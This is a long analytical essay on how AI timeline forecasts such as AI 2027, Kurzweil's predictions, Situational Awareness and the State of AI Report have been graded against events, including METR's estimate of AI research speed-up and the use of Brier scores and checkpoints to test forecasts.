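| METR's figure for total speed-up | Part due to AI | Implied speed-up in research on algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end of the range) | 1.24 | 1.5 |
| 1.4 (index with all developers) | 1.32 | 1.6 |
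| 1.9 (index with Anthropic only) | 1.72 | 2.4 |
| 3 (high end of the range) | 2.6 | 4.2 |

Reality is ahead of the 1.9 in AI 2027 on METR's central figure, but behind it on METR's low figure or on the index with all developers. Whether AI 2027 was too slow therefore depends on which part of METR's range is right, and most of the evidence that could narrow the range is not public.

The speed-up of 1.7 surprised the authors. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the fastest of the three.

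When someone measures something that a forecaster thought 4% likely, either the forecast or the measurement is wrong, and a sensible forecaster gives some weight to both possibilities. If METR's findings were ten times as likely when the true speed-up is 1.7 or more as when it is lower, the 4% should rise to about 29%. If they were fifty times as likely, it should rise to about 68%. A forecaster who thinks the old model was badly wrong can go higher. Lifland and colleagues did think they had got something wrong, and they looked at several possible faults in the model without reaching a firm conclusion.

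They then estimated the date of SAR in several ways.

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
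| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method takes thousands of simulated futures and discards every one that doesn't match METR's estimate of 1.7. This is a reasonable way to update a model, but it treats the estimate as certain, and the runs it keeps were extremely fast outliers in the original model. When the authors also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later.

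Most of the other methods leave out further acceleration from AI, so their dates could be too late. The dates could also be too early, since several of the methods depend on the same company's data or on staff self-reports. The authors considered SAR likely in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. Their individual estimates for TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. They said they had published quickly because the matter was urgent, and that the modelling might contain errors, but probably none that would change the main conclusions.

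### Arguments over the METR estimate

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks the result is a bigger deal than it sounds. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked backwards from a doubling of overall progress. Because part of progress comes from buying chips, algorithms must be improving about 2 to 3 times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and if labour and experiments matter equally, labour must increase by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or 4 to 9 times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's final guess was about 10 times. Anthropic's staff, asked informally, had estimated about 12.

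Cotra thinks the agreement between 10 and 12 supports METR's estimate, while Tadepalli sees it as a reason for doubt. Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but he changed his mind when he thought about what such a speed-up would mean.

He considered a speed-up of 7, which in a model by Greenblatt is enough for AI to make overall progress about 1.6 times as fast. If each researcher worked 7 times as fast, he calculated, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. The 98% follows if a team four times as large gets only twice as much done, because 7 times the speed is then worth 49 times the staff. He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree to that swap. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues to avoid going back from the newest models to GPT-5.2.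 By the same calculation, that is a speed-up of only 1.3.

OpenAI is a different company from Anthropic, and its question measures only the gain since GPT-5.2, but the question is better because people find it easier to imagine losing colleagues than to put a number on their own speed. The staff figures came from emoji polls on Slack, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had similarly criticized a survey in an earlier Anthropic report, citing its small sample, its wording, and people's difficulty judging how much AI helps them.

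Tadepalli's other main objection is that METR ruled out training compute as the main cause of the acceleration, but not the computing power researchers use to test ideas. If that computing power had grown at twice its usual rate, Greenblatt's model would predict 1.24 times normal progress with no extra help from AI. That increase is about a quarter of the acceleration METR found, so it would lower the 80% without making AI a minor cause. Tadepalli expects computing power for experiments to matter about as much as AI does, which would require it to have grown faster than in his example.

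Some of the acceleration from extra spending on experiments may also count as "due to AI." Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would be crazy not to buy more computing power for experiments once AI had made its researchers more productive. If so, AI caused some of that spending. But a company can't keep raising its spending on experiments at the same rate for long, so this part of the acceleration is less likely to lead to further acceleration.

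His last piece of evidence is that Google DeepMind's newest Gemini models have caught up in public tests, even though DeepMind's research seemed less automated than Anthropic's. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside the companies knows how their unreleased models compare.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took the opposite view. He was not surprised, though he was surprised that others were. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.) Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier, when it released Claude Opus 5.5. He argues that people who changed their views a lot in response to METR had estimated badly before. He wanted fewer redactions, and wants Congress to obtain the full report.

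None of this has changed METR's estimate so far. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added evidence from publicly available models and reported that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

### Whether a 2027 date vindicates the scenario

The November update is subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The "after all" is premature, because SAR hasn't arrived and a new forecast that agrees with an old one by the same people doesn't confirm it.

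AI 2027 described what its authors thought would happen, including what companies and governments would do, whereas the November forecast describes what would happen if nobody deliberately slowed down. The authors want companies to slow down or pause, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, so that condition could easily not hold.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the chance of a slowdown is 30%, and that the chance of SAR in 2027 is 70% without a slowdown and 10% with one. The overall chance of SAR in 2027 is then 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 52%, well below the 70% forecast that assumes no slowdown.

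The condition also makes the forecast harder to grade. If 2028 begins without a SAR, the authors can point to any pause that took place, and critics can reply that it was too short to matter. To prevent this argument, somebody would have to say beforehand how long a pause must last to count as substantial and how many companies must join it.

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when he published AI 2027, and by January 2026 it had moved to the end of 2030. If SAR does arrive in 2027, AI 2027 will deserve a lot of credit for the year, more than its authors' medians or the careful model that replaced it. It would still have been wrong about China's national project and the size of the leading company's lead, and its time horizon would have been far too high.

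### Testing the revisions

Forecasters can reasonably change their forecasts, but the probability they give a fixed event shouldn't drift in a predictable direction. If a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 40% chance today and expects to say 60% next year, they should say 60% now. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might give tomorrow.

Medians don't have to pass this test exactly, because they move later as time passes without the event, though only slightly at first. On the lognormal curve used earlier as an illustration, with a median of four years from April 2025, nine uneventful months move the median less than two weeks later. Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years later in that time, so almost all of the change came from new evidence and the new model.

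Kokotajlo's AGI medians moved earlier four times, then later four times, then earlier again. Six of the eight moves after the first went in the same direction as the one before. That suggests he changed his mind in several small steps when he could have done it in one, but the evidence is weak. If a coin flip had decided the direction of each move, nine moves would include two or fewer changes of direction about 14% of the time. The three figures from August 2025 to January 2026 are also so close together that they may be one move.

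By April 2025, Lifland's median had fallen from 2060 to 2031 in five steps. It then rose to 2035 within the year, so extrapolating from the earlier changes would have gotten the direction wrong.

Mowshowitz's argument that a big update proves an earlier mistake is too strong by this test, because a forecaster who gives something a 4% chance should see it happen one time in 25. But if his evidence is right and a speed-up of 1.5 was public six weeks before METR's assessment, some of November's move was foreseeable, and the authors' dates should have started moving in September. They publish only every few months, so outsiders can't tell whether their private estimates moved then. Tadepalli suspects that people respond more strongly to evidence for early dates than to evidence for late ones.

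Lifland has three times set his own dates later than the model's. In April 2025 he chose a later median for a Superhuman Coder in case the model had undiscovered faults. It did, and correcting them moved its dates later. In January 2026 he did the same for an Automated Coder, but in April the evidence moved the dates earlier. In August he again chose later dates than the model's, though by a smaller margin, and METR's findings again pointed to earlier ones. Three cases are too few to show a bias, but there is no longer much reason to assume that unknown faults in a model make its dates too early.

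The headline forecasts from before and after August 2026 are not directly comparable, because the later ones assume that nobody slows down. AGI before 2028 is normally more likely under that condition, so some of the move towards earlier dates since then could come from the change of question. To separate this effect from a real change of view, the authors would have to say what their older forecasts would have been under the new condition.

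## How other dated AI forecasts were graded

Graders of AI 2027 have reached different estimates of its pace, but they have not split over whether the scenario was mostly right or mostly wrong. Graders did split that way over an older forecast. The inventor Ray Kurzweil graded his own predictions for 2009 and found 86% of them right or nearly right. Two groups of volunteers graded predictions from the same book and got 42% and 30%.

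### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He based these forecasts on his "law of accelerating returns", the idea that information technologies get cheaper and more powerful at a smooth exponential rate, even during wars and recessions.

Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, counted 147 predictions for 2009. He marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong.

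Stuart Armstrong, an AI researcher, wasn't satisfied with the ratings he could find, so he organised his own. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), nine volunteers marked 172 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false), with 3 for "cannot decide". Only one of the nine marked all 172. A second group marked the predictions on Youtopia, a site where volunteers earned points. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh later used Kurzweil's book as one of five case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014).

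Armstrong later repeated the exercise. His call for volunteers, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, offered each volunteer 105 statements in random order and the same five-point scale. Thirty-four people returned 3,078 grades. Kokotajlo was one of the graders, a year before he wrote his own dated scenario.

| Marker | Year described | Claims | Right | Undecided or partly right | Wrong |
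|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 65% |

The volunteers' rows count "weakly true" as right and "weakly false" as wrong.

Lateness explains little of the gap between Kurzweil's grades and the volunteers' for 2009. Kurzweil's 12 "essentially correct" claims were a few years off, but he counts them as successes, arguing that the book specified decades and not years. Without them, his success rate is still 78%. The volunteers' list has 25 more claims than his, but that doesn't explain much either. If all 25 were wrong, his 127 successes would still be 74% of the 172 claims on their list.

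Some of Kurzweil's grades also depended on how he read the wording. The book predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he marked this as correct because people carry phones in shirt pockets and wear iPods as pins. He also defended the claim that three-dimensional chips are "commonly used", because most makers of image sensors and tiny mechanical sensors stack their chips, though he granted that this was not yet true of all chips. A grader who read "commonly" and "embedded" in their usual senses would mark both claims lower.

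Readings this lenient can make a forecast look easier. Kurzweil told an audience in 2005 that computers would disappear by 2010. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* points out that if smartphones and pocket organisers count as computers disappearing, that had already happened when he spoke. On Arb's scale, the lenient reading would raise the forecast's mark for correctness but lower its mark for difficulty.

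The volunteers could have been wrong too. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that they might not know which technologies already existed or how many people used them. Kurzweil says that no telephone translator was on sale in June 2009, but that by December translation apps were among the most popular for smartphones. A volunteer grading from memory a few years later could easily miss that. The commenter proposed showing the volunteers Kurzweil's arguments and seeing how much their grades changed, which would separate ignorance of the facts from disagreement about wording.

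The score also depends on how the marker splits the text, as with Clarke's sentence about robots. The book predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second true, which scores one out of two if you count two claims and zero out of one if you count a single claim. The second half was also much easier to get right, since it predicted that most roads would stay as they were.

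Armstrong called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". He pointed out that Kurzweil's predictions weren't answers to yes-or-no questions, so getting even 30% correct is much better than chance. That seems right, though nobody knows what the chance rate would be, and a fairer comparison would be with other people's forecasts from 1999.

In the 2019 results, a claim's grade could depend a good deal on who marked it. The typical spread between markers was about one step on the five-point scale. They disagreed most about the claim that a student's not having a computer was "rarely an issue", which many marked true and many marked false. They agreed completely on only five claims, mostly about virtual reality, and marked all five false.

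Armstrong told the markers to judge the predictions as of 2019, and the choice of year also mattered. Kurzweil had predicted that most meetings and most contact between teachers and students would be remote by 2019. This was false in 2019 but became true for a while in 2020 because of the pandemic.

Some readers thought that Kurzweil was mostly right but late, since many of his claims for 2009 seemed true by 2019. As with AI 2027's uplift figures, the delay could be a fixed lag or a slower pace. If everything comes ten years late, his claims for 2019 should seem mostly true by 2029. If everything takes twice as long, counting from 1999, they should seem so by 2039, which is a pace multiplier of 0.5. One reader gave the fixed lag a 15% chance and the slower pace 25%, leaving a 60% chance that neither was right.

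### Four reviews of "Situational Awareness"

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay. He called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI could do the work of an AI researcher, and expected the US government to start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Most of the argument is based on orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Aschenbrenner expected training compute to grow by half an order of magnitude (a factor of about 3.2) a year, and algorithms to improve at the same rate.

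At least four people have checked Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* against later events. Nathan Delisle audited the essay's numbers after one year, in June 2025. For *How did Leopold do?*, published in March 2026, Harris had Anthropic's model Claude do the analysis and Google's Gemini look for faults in it. Edison's *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, from June 2026, gave eight verdicts: three claims on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, an essay from May 2026, covers the politics in more detail than the others.

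| Claim | Delisle, June 2025 | Harris, March 2026 | Edison, June 2026 | *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in AI data centres and chips | On schedule | Ahead | Ahead | Supported |
| Better algorithms | On schedule, very uncertain | Ahead | On track | Broadly supported |
| $100 billion in AI revenue by mid-2026 | Several months behind | Behind | Behind, but not among the eight | Not reached by Google |
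| Open models fall behind | Not graded | Wrong | Wrong | Chinese companies reproduced the methods |
| Government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Not graded | Behind, but not due | Open | Not happening so far |

The reviewers agree about investment, which is easy to count. They say the most different things about revenue.

*How did Leopold do?* compared Aschenbrenner's forecast of $100 billion with a best figure of $60 billion, and Harris first called the forecast his clearest miss. Harris softened the wording after a reader objected that being off by less than a factor of two wasn't so bad, especially before April. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put OpenAI and Anthropic together at about $55 billion at the end of March, so the $60 billion looks like a combined figure. By August the two had reached $105 billion. In Todd's comparison of forecasts, they passed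 $100 billion in July, which would mean Aschenbrenner's forecast came true about a month late, four months after Harris's verdict.

But the forecast may have been about one company. Delisle checked companies separately, and *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* treats the $100 billion as a threshold for Google alone. No AI developer had reached it by mid-2026. If Anthropic's annualised revenue keeps growing as it did from July to October, it will pass $100 billion in late January 2027. That would be nearly 32 months after the essay instead of the forecast 24, or about 0.75 times the forecast pace.

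A third reading counts the whole industry, which had annualised revenue of about $175 billion in June 2026, according to an estimate that You and Bye cite. On that reading he was too cautious. You and Bye add that when customers buy through a cloud provider, Anthropic books the full price and OpenAI books only its share, so even the combined figure mixes two measures.

The claim about better algorithms has the opposite problem, because almost any evidence would be consistent with it. Delisle estimated three sources of savings since GPT-4 and multiplied them, getting a factor of about 3.5 with cautious figures and 10 with optimistic ones. He spread these over 15 months, which gave 0.4 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, a range that includes the forecast of 0.5. But OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 27 months before the audit. Over 27 months the same factors give 0.24 to 0.44, all below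 the forecast. Delisle warned that anything from 0.2 to 0.8 was plausible, so this doesn't show that Aschenbrenner was wrong, but it does make "on schedule" a weak verdict.

Edison cited Delisle's audit as the evidence for marking this claim on track, and used Harris's $60 billion figure when discussing revenue. Claude helped Edison a lot with research and drafting, and had also done Harris's analysis. So some of the agreement between the reviews is the same judgement repeated.

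The most disputed verdict is the one on open models. Aschenbrenner expected open models, whose weights anyone can download, to fall behind as American companies kept their best methods secret. Edison marked this wrong because the best Chinese open models were only three to six months behind. The prediction was right if it meant only that the very best models would stay private, but Edison rejected that reading because Aschenbrenner's policy advice depends on the broader one.

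A commenter replied that open models were still far behind and that investors clearly thought private models had an advantage. Edison accepted that "open source fades" and "secrecy gives a lasting advantage" are different claims, and that someone could call the first wrong and the second unresolved. Edison had said in advance that a gap of more than about 18 months for two generations of models in a row would reverse the verdict.

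### The State of AI Report's yearly predictions

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which the following year's edition grades. By the publisher's own count (State of AI Report, 2026), the 69 graded forecasts made from 2018 to 2025 include 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The success rate is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if a partial hit counts as half.

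Kurzweil also graded his own predictions, and got a far higher score. The difference between his rules and State of AI's may matter more than who did the grading. Each State of AI prediction needs a deadline and either a named event or a threshold. The publisher doesn't edit the wording afterwards, and gives a short reason for every verdict so that readers can dispute it.

The publisher is also strict about lateness. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It marked this a miss in 2019, although chips were at the centre of American export controls by 2022. It also marked as a miss its 2023 prediction that someone would spend over $1 billion training one model, which later came true. Under Kurzweil's rule about decades, both would probably have counted as "essentially correct".

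The publisher finds that it is better at predicting technology and companies than governments and deals. Its 2018 to 2024 predictions scored 75% for industry, 63% for research, and 38% for both geopolitics and investment. This resembles Nardo's argument about Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, but the evidence is thin because there are only four predictions each on geopolitics and investment. Changing one miss into a hit would move either score by 25 points. Policy predictions also scored 67%, higher than research. The subject table adds up to 57 predictions, although the publisher says it graded 59 from those years.

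Many of the predictions were of unusual events, such as a particular takeover collapsing, so a hit rate of 48% may be better than it sounds. The publisher argues that it could have scored well by predicting that nothing unusual would happen. That's a fair defence, but the predictions had no probabilities attached, so nobody can check how surprising the hits were.

### Forecasts given as numbers

Numerical forecasts are less open to these arguments. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran a survey for 2025 in which 421 people forecast test scores, revenue and risk levels. Epoch AI, AI Digest and the AI Futures Project analysed the results together.

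| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

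Of the forecasts for the five tests, only the one for coding was too high, so the survey doesn't show that forecasters exaggerate progress on tests. Their revenue forecast was too low by nearly half, and their forecast of public concern was too high by a factor of about three.

Even here, the grading wasn't completely mechanical. Epoch AI first published an OSWorld result of 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%, which raised the forecasters' error from about 6 points to nearly 13. The revenue question listed the companies' combined revenue as $4.7 billion, but that figure was out of date, and by the end of 2024 revenue was about $6.4 billion. The median forecaster expected revenue to grow by a factor of 3.4, which gives about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. Roughly 40% of the error therefore came from the outdated figure, and the rest from revenue growing faster than forecasters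 expected.

Four other questions asked for probabilities, so they can be graded with a standard measure, the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't), and lower is better. The median forecasts were a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three went up. The score for these three is (0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3, or 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

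Three questions are far too few to judge forecasters by. A fourth, on persuasion, could not be graded because OpenAI dropped that category during the year. If OpenAI had kept the category and its level had not changed, the forecasters' 40% forecast would have improved their average score to 0.23, slightly better than guessing.

Half of the survey's respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and about half of its questions were on tests related to automating AI research. Epoch AI describes the survey as a way to track something like the worldview of AI 2027. These choices make it useful for checking AI 2027 but less informative about forecasters in general.

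In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts from a wider range of people. Some came from the panel described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), in which 339 experts make forecasts every month. He found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

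Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and also graded his own forecasts. Of his five formal forecasts, he judged that three fell within the range he had given and two were much too slow. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel predicted, but it reached 94% in September. He predicted 23% for the same date on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, but AI reached 53% a year early.

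AI progress in mathematics was faster than almost everyone forecast. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

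His verdict on company leaders seems kinder than his own numbers warrant. He writes that when they said something would happen in six months, it took between six and 18. That is 0.33 to 1 times the predicted pace, or 0.5 at the 12-month midpoint, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 for AI 2027 in August. An error of a few months is large for a six-month forecast.

The title of Todd's post says that almost everyone underestimated AI, but that depends on whose forecasts he compares. The AI Digest respondents forecast a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025, which was within a point of the actual result. Todd made his forecast eight months after that survey opened and expected a lower score a year later. The two forecasts may differ slightly in which results count, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

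Todd also graded the forecasts in October, before the end of 2026, which made underestimates easier to find than overestimates. A forecast is clearly too low once the actual score or revenue has passed it, but one that looks too high could still come true by 31 December. For example, Todd suspects that his own estimate of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of the year is too high, but he couldn't yet mark it as a miss.

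### How far the counting rules move a score

A grader has to decide how much credit to give a partly correct claim. The table shows some of the scores above recalculated in three ways, with Kurzweil's "essentially correct" claims and the volunteers' "cannot decide" marks counted as partial hits.

| Set of marks | Full hits only | Half credit for partial hits | Full credit for partial hits |
|---|---|---|---|
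| Kurzweil on 2009 | 78% | 88% | 98% |
| Nine volunteers on 2009 | 42% | 48% | 54% |
| State of AI Report, all 69 forecasts | 48% | 57% | 67% |
| State of AI Report, forecasts from 2025 | 20% | 45% | 70% |

The score for the State of AI forecasts made in 2025 depends heavily on how partial hits are counted, because five of the ten were partial hits, compared with eight of 59 in the seven earlier years. The publisher's overall score fell by five points that year when only full hits counted, but by two when partial hits received half credit.

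Changing how partial credit is counted doesn't settle the argument over Kurzweil's predictions, though. Even his strictest score for himself is 24 points above the volunteers' most lenient one, so someone would have to recheck the individual claims to resolve it.

Grading one's own forecasts is therefore riskiest when the forecasts are vague. The State of AI Report's publisher had as much reason as Kurzweil to be generous, but it had written down thresholds and deadlines that made generosity easy to spot. An outside grader would be most useful for its 13 partial hits, which the publisher itself tells readers to be suspicious of.

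The choice of claims can affect a score as much as the grades do. Edison rated three claims on track, which is 75% of the four with a verdict but 38% of all eight. Edison also disclosed leaving out two claims that weren't going well, on revenue and on whether progress would feel like a shocking leap. Adding both as misses to the four with a verdict gives three out of six, or 50%. "On track" also doesn't mean correct, because some of those claims describe trends that continue until 2027.

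Kurzweil can fairly complain about selection in the other direction. One critic listed eight of his predictions, three accurate and five false, and left out well over a hundred others. Eight hand-picked claims can't show much about the full list of 147, although the critic's 38% accuracy figure was between the results the two volunteer groups got from that list.

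## Whether dates make a forecaster more accountable than undated signposts

The forecasts graded so far all had dates. A lot of what companies and researchers publish about future AI names an event to watch for but gives no year. Dates make forecasters easier to check, but a grader can't work out from a date alone how much a miss should count. Most of the AI 2027 checkpoints that came due first were weak evidence about the claim people care about most, a takeoff in 2027.

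### The case for dates

The argument that dates make forecasters more accountable has three premises. First, an event predicted without a date can never be late, so the forecaster can always say it is still to come. Second, a date sets a day when people will ask what happened and the forecaster's silence would look odd. Third, if a forecaster publishes a whole path, with values for several dates, anyone can calculate how far actual events have differed from it.

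In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027. Under a LessWrong post about this forecast, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a reader remarked that the company's claim had become firmer over time and had then stopped appearing in its posts for a while. The reader noticed this more than a year before the deadline. The silence would probably have been harder to notice if the forecast had not included a date.

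Outsiders also measure progress against published paths. Wunan, in *Wunan's Shortform*, quoted a thread about a survey in which a company's heaviest AI users reported a median speed-up of 2x and a mean above 3x. The thread's writer said that those numbers, if taken at face value, would put progress ahead of even the most aggressive scenarios, including AI 2027. The published path made the comparison easy, but its accuracy depended on the survey answers, which the writer suspected were exaggerated.

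### A threshold with no year

Anthropic's safety framework, by contrast, defines a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, overall capabilities must be progressing, or Anthropic must expect them to progress, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research. The cause must also plausibly be AI doing the research, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

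The first premise is right because the definition includes a number but no year. Whether Anthropic reached the threshold in 2024 or 2040, the date would not count against anyone's foresight.

People have still held the company to it. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that Anthropic would have told readers more in August by calling its research speed-up "roughly two" instead of less than two. In early November the company wrote in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's report that the company already had.

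A date would not have made this serious dispute any clearer, because it was about whether the event had happened and whether the company had admitted it promptly. Similarly, METR concluded in May that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. People can use an undated threshold to hold a company accountable for its conduct, and conduct matters more than foresight if the threshold exists to trigger safeguards.

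AI 2027 makes a dated claim about a narrower version of the same quantity, an AI research uplift of 1.9 by the end of 2026. Lifland and colleagues could use the date to work out that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. People could say only that Anthropic had crossed the undated threshold or was close to it. But both conclusions depend on the same METR estimate and the same redacted evidence, and dating the claim did not make that evidence public.

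### How much a miss refutes

Kokotajlo and colleagues offered AI 2027 as one of many possible futures. Even an author with perfect judgement will get some details of such a story wrong, so a single wrong detail refutes very little.

A missed date can still count against the probability forecasts behind the scenario. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues published the following dates for the Automated Coder (AC), assuming that nobody deliberately slows down.

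| Forecaster | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo gave only a 10% chance that AC would not arrive by April 2030. Lifland gave that outcome nearly a 50% chance, and his probability doesn't fall to 10% until October 2070. The next few years could therefore provide much stronger evidence against Kokotajlo's forecast than against Lifland's. All three forecasters gave a fairly low chance of AC by March 2027, when coding becomes fully automatic in the story, so a miss on the scenario's most important checkpoint would count little against any of their forecasts.

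They moved their dates earlier in November, so they now have more to lose in 2027.

### What a score would need

The Brier score, the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, rewards forecasters for being right and for knowing how sure to be. To use it, a grader needs a claim that is clearly true or false by some date, a source that settles it, and a probability stated beforehand. AI 2027's coding checkpoint, a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025, comes close but lacks a stated probability. If the team had said it was 60% sure, the penalty for the miss would have been (0.6 − 0)², or 0.36. At 90%, it would have been 0.81.

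Without probabilities, a grader can only treat each claim as certain, so a correct claim scores 0 and a wrong one scores 1. Spicer found 19 of the 2021 essay's claims right and 7 wrong, leaving aside the ambiguous ones. That averages 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. But Kokotajlo never claimed to be certain. If he had given every claim a 75% chance, the essay would score 0.20. Whether the essay beats guessing therefore depends on how sure the grader assumes he was.

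Forecasters can also expect a better score when they state their actual confidence. If a forecaster believes a claim is 70% likely, they can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so and a worse score of 0.30 by claiming certainty. In a scenario without probabilities, an author faces no such penalty for sounding surer than they are.

A handful of claims isn't enough, however. Suppose a forecaster gives 15 independent claims an 80% chance each. If 80% is correct, the expected score is 0.16, and luck typically moves the actual score by about 0.06. If the true chance is only 60%, the expected score is 0.28. A grader could barely tell these two cases apart with 15 independent claims. The claims in a scenario aren't independent, so a grader would need more of them.

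Someone must also decide which sentences to grade. The AI Futures Project made that choice itself when it graded the 2025 chapters of its scenario, AI 2027. A reader pointed out that the scenario had seemed to imply that the leading company would keep its best model to itself for at least four months, and that the grading hadn't commented on this. The reader thought the real delay was about one month. The project marked as correct the claim that companies update their models "frequently", but the same reader took this to mean daily or weekly training on the news and gave it a B or B-minus.

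Outside critics can also pick the wrong sentences. In the comments on Newman's post at Second Thoughts, a reply explained that AI 2027 hadn't depicted much AI propaganda by mid-2026. That prediction came from the 2021 essay. A numbered list of claims published with the scenario would have prevented both problems.

### Which checkpoints can tell two views apart

A precise, dated checkpoint can prove correct and still be nearly useless as evidence, because people who disagree about the future may all have expected it. Its value as evidence depends on how much more likely it is under one view than under another.

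If a fast view of AI (takeoff around 2027) and a slow one (not before the mid-2030s) seem equally likely, a checkpoint that comes true may do little to separate them. If it had a 90% chance under the fast view and an 80% chance under the slow one, the odds between the views barely move, to 90 to 80, or about 53:47. If the chances were 60% and 10%, the odds become 60 to 10, or about 86:14. It would take about 15 independent checkpoints of the first kind coming true to move the odds as far as one of the second kind.

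The table applies this to some AI 2027 checkpoints. Neither side published probabilities for them, so the ones here are rough guesses for illustration.

| Checkpoint | Fast view | Slow view | Result | Even odds become (fast:slow) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants on sale in 2025, but few people use them | 90% | 85% | Hit | 51:49 |
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by August 2025 | 60% | 45% | Miss | 42:58 |
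| Leading company earns $55 billion a year by the end of 2026 | 50% | 15% | Hit | 77:23 |
| 80% time horizon of three working weeks by the end of 2026 | 40% | 2% | Almost certain miss | 38:62 |
| AI research uplift of 1.9 by the end of 2026 | 60% | 5% | No direct measurement | 92:8 if true, 30:70 if false |

Multiplying the first four results together as if they were independent gives odds of 61:39 in favour of the fast view. But the slow view's 15% for the revenue checkpoint is a guess, and changing it to 30% would shift the odds to 44:56, in favour of the slow view. Nobody has directly measured research uplift, the checkpoint that would best distinguish the two views.

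The early checkpoints mostly do little to distinguish between views of the future, because people with different views often agree about next year's test scores. Epoch AI compared respondents to the 2025 forecasting survey who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group tended to forecast higher scores, but the two groups were about equally accurate over the whole survey. The later-date group's small advantage wasn't statistically significant.

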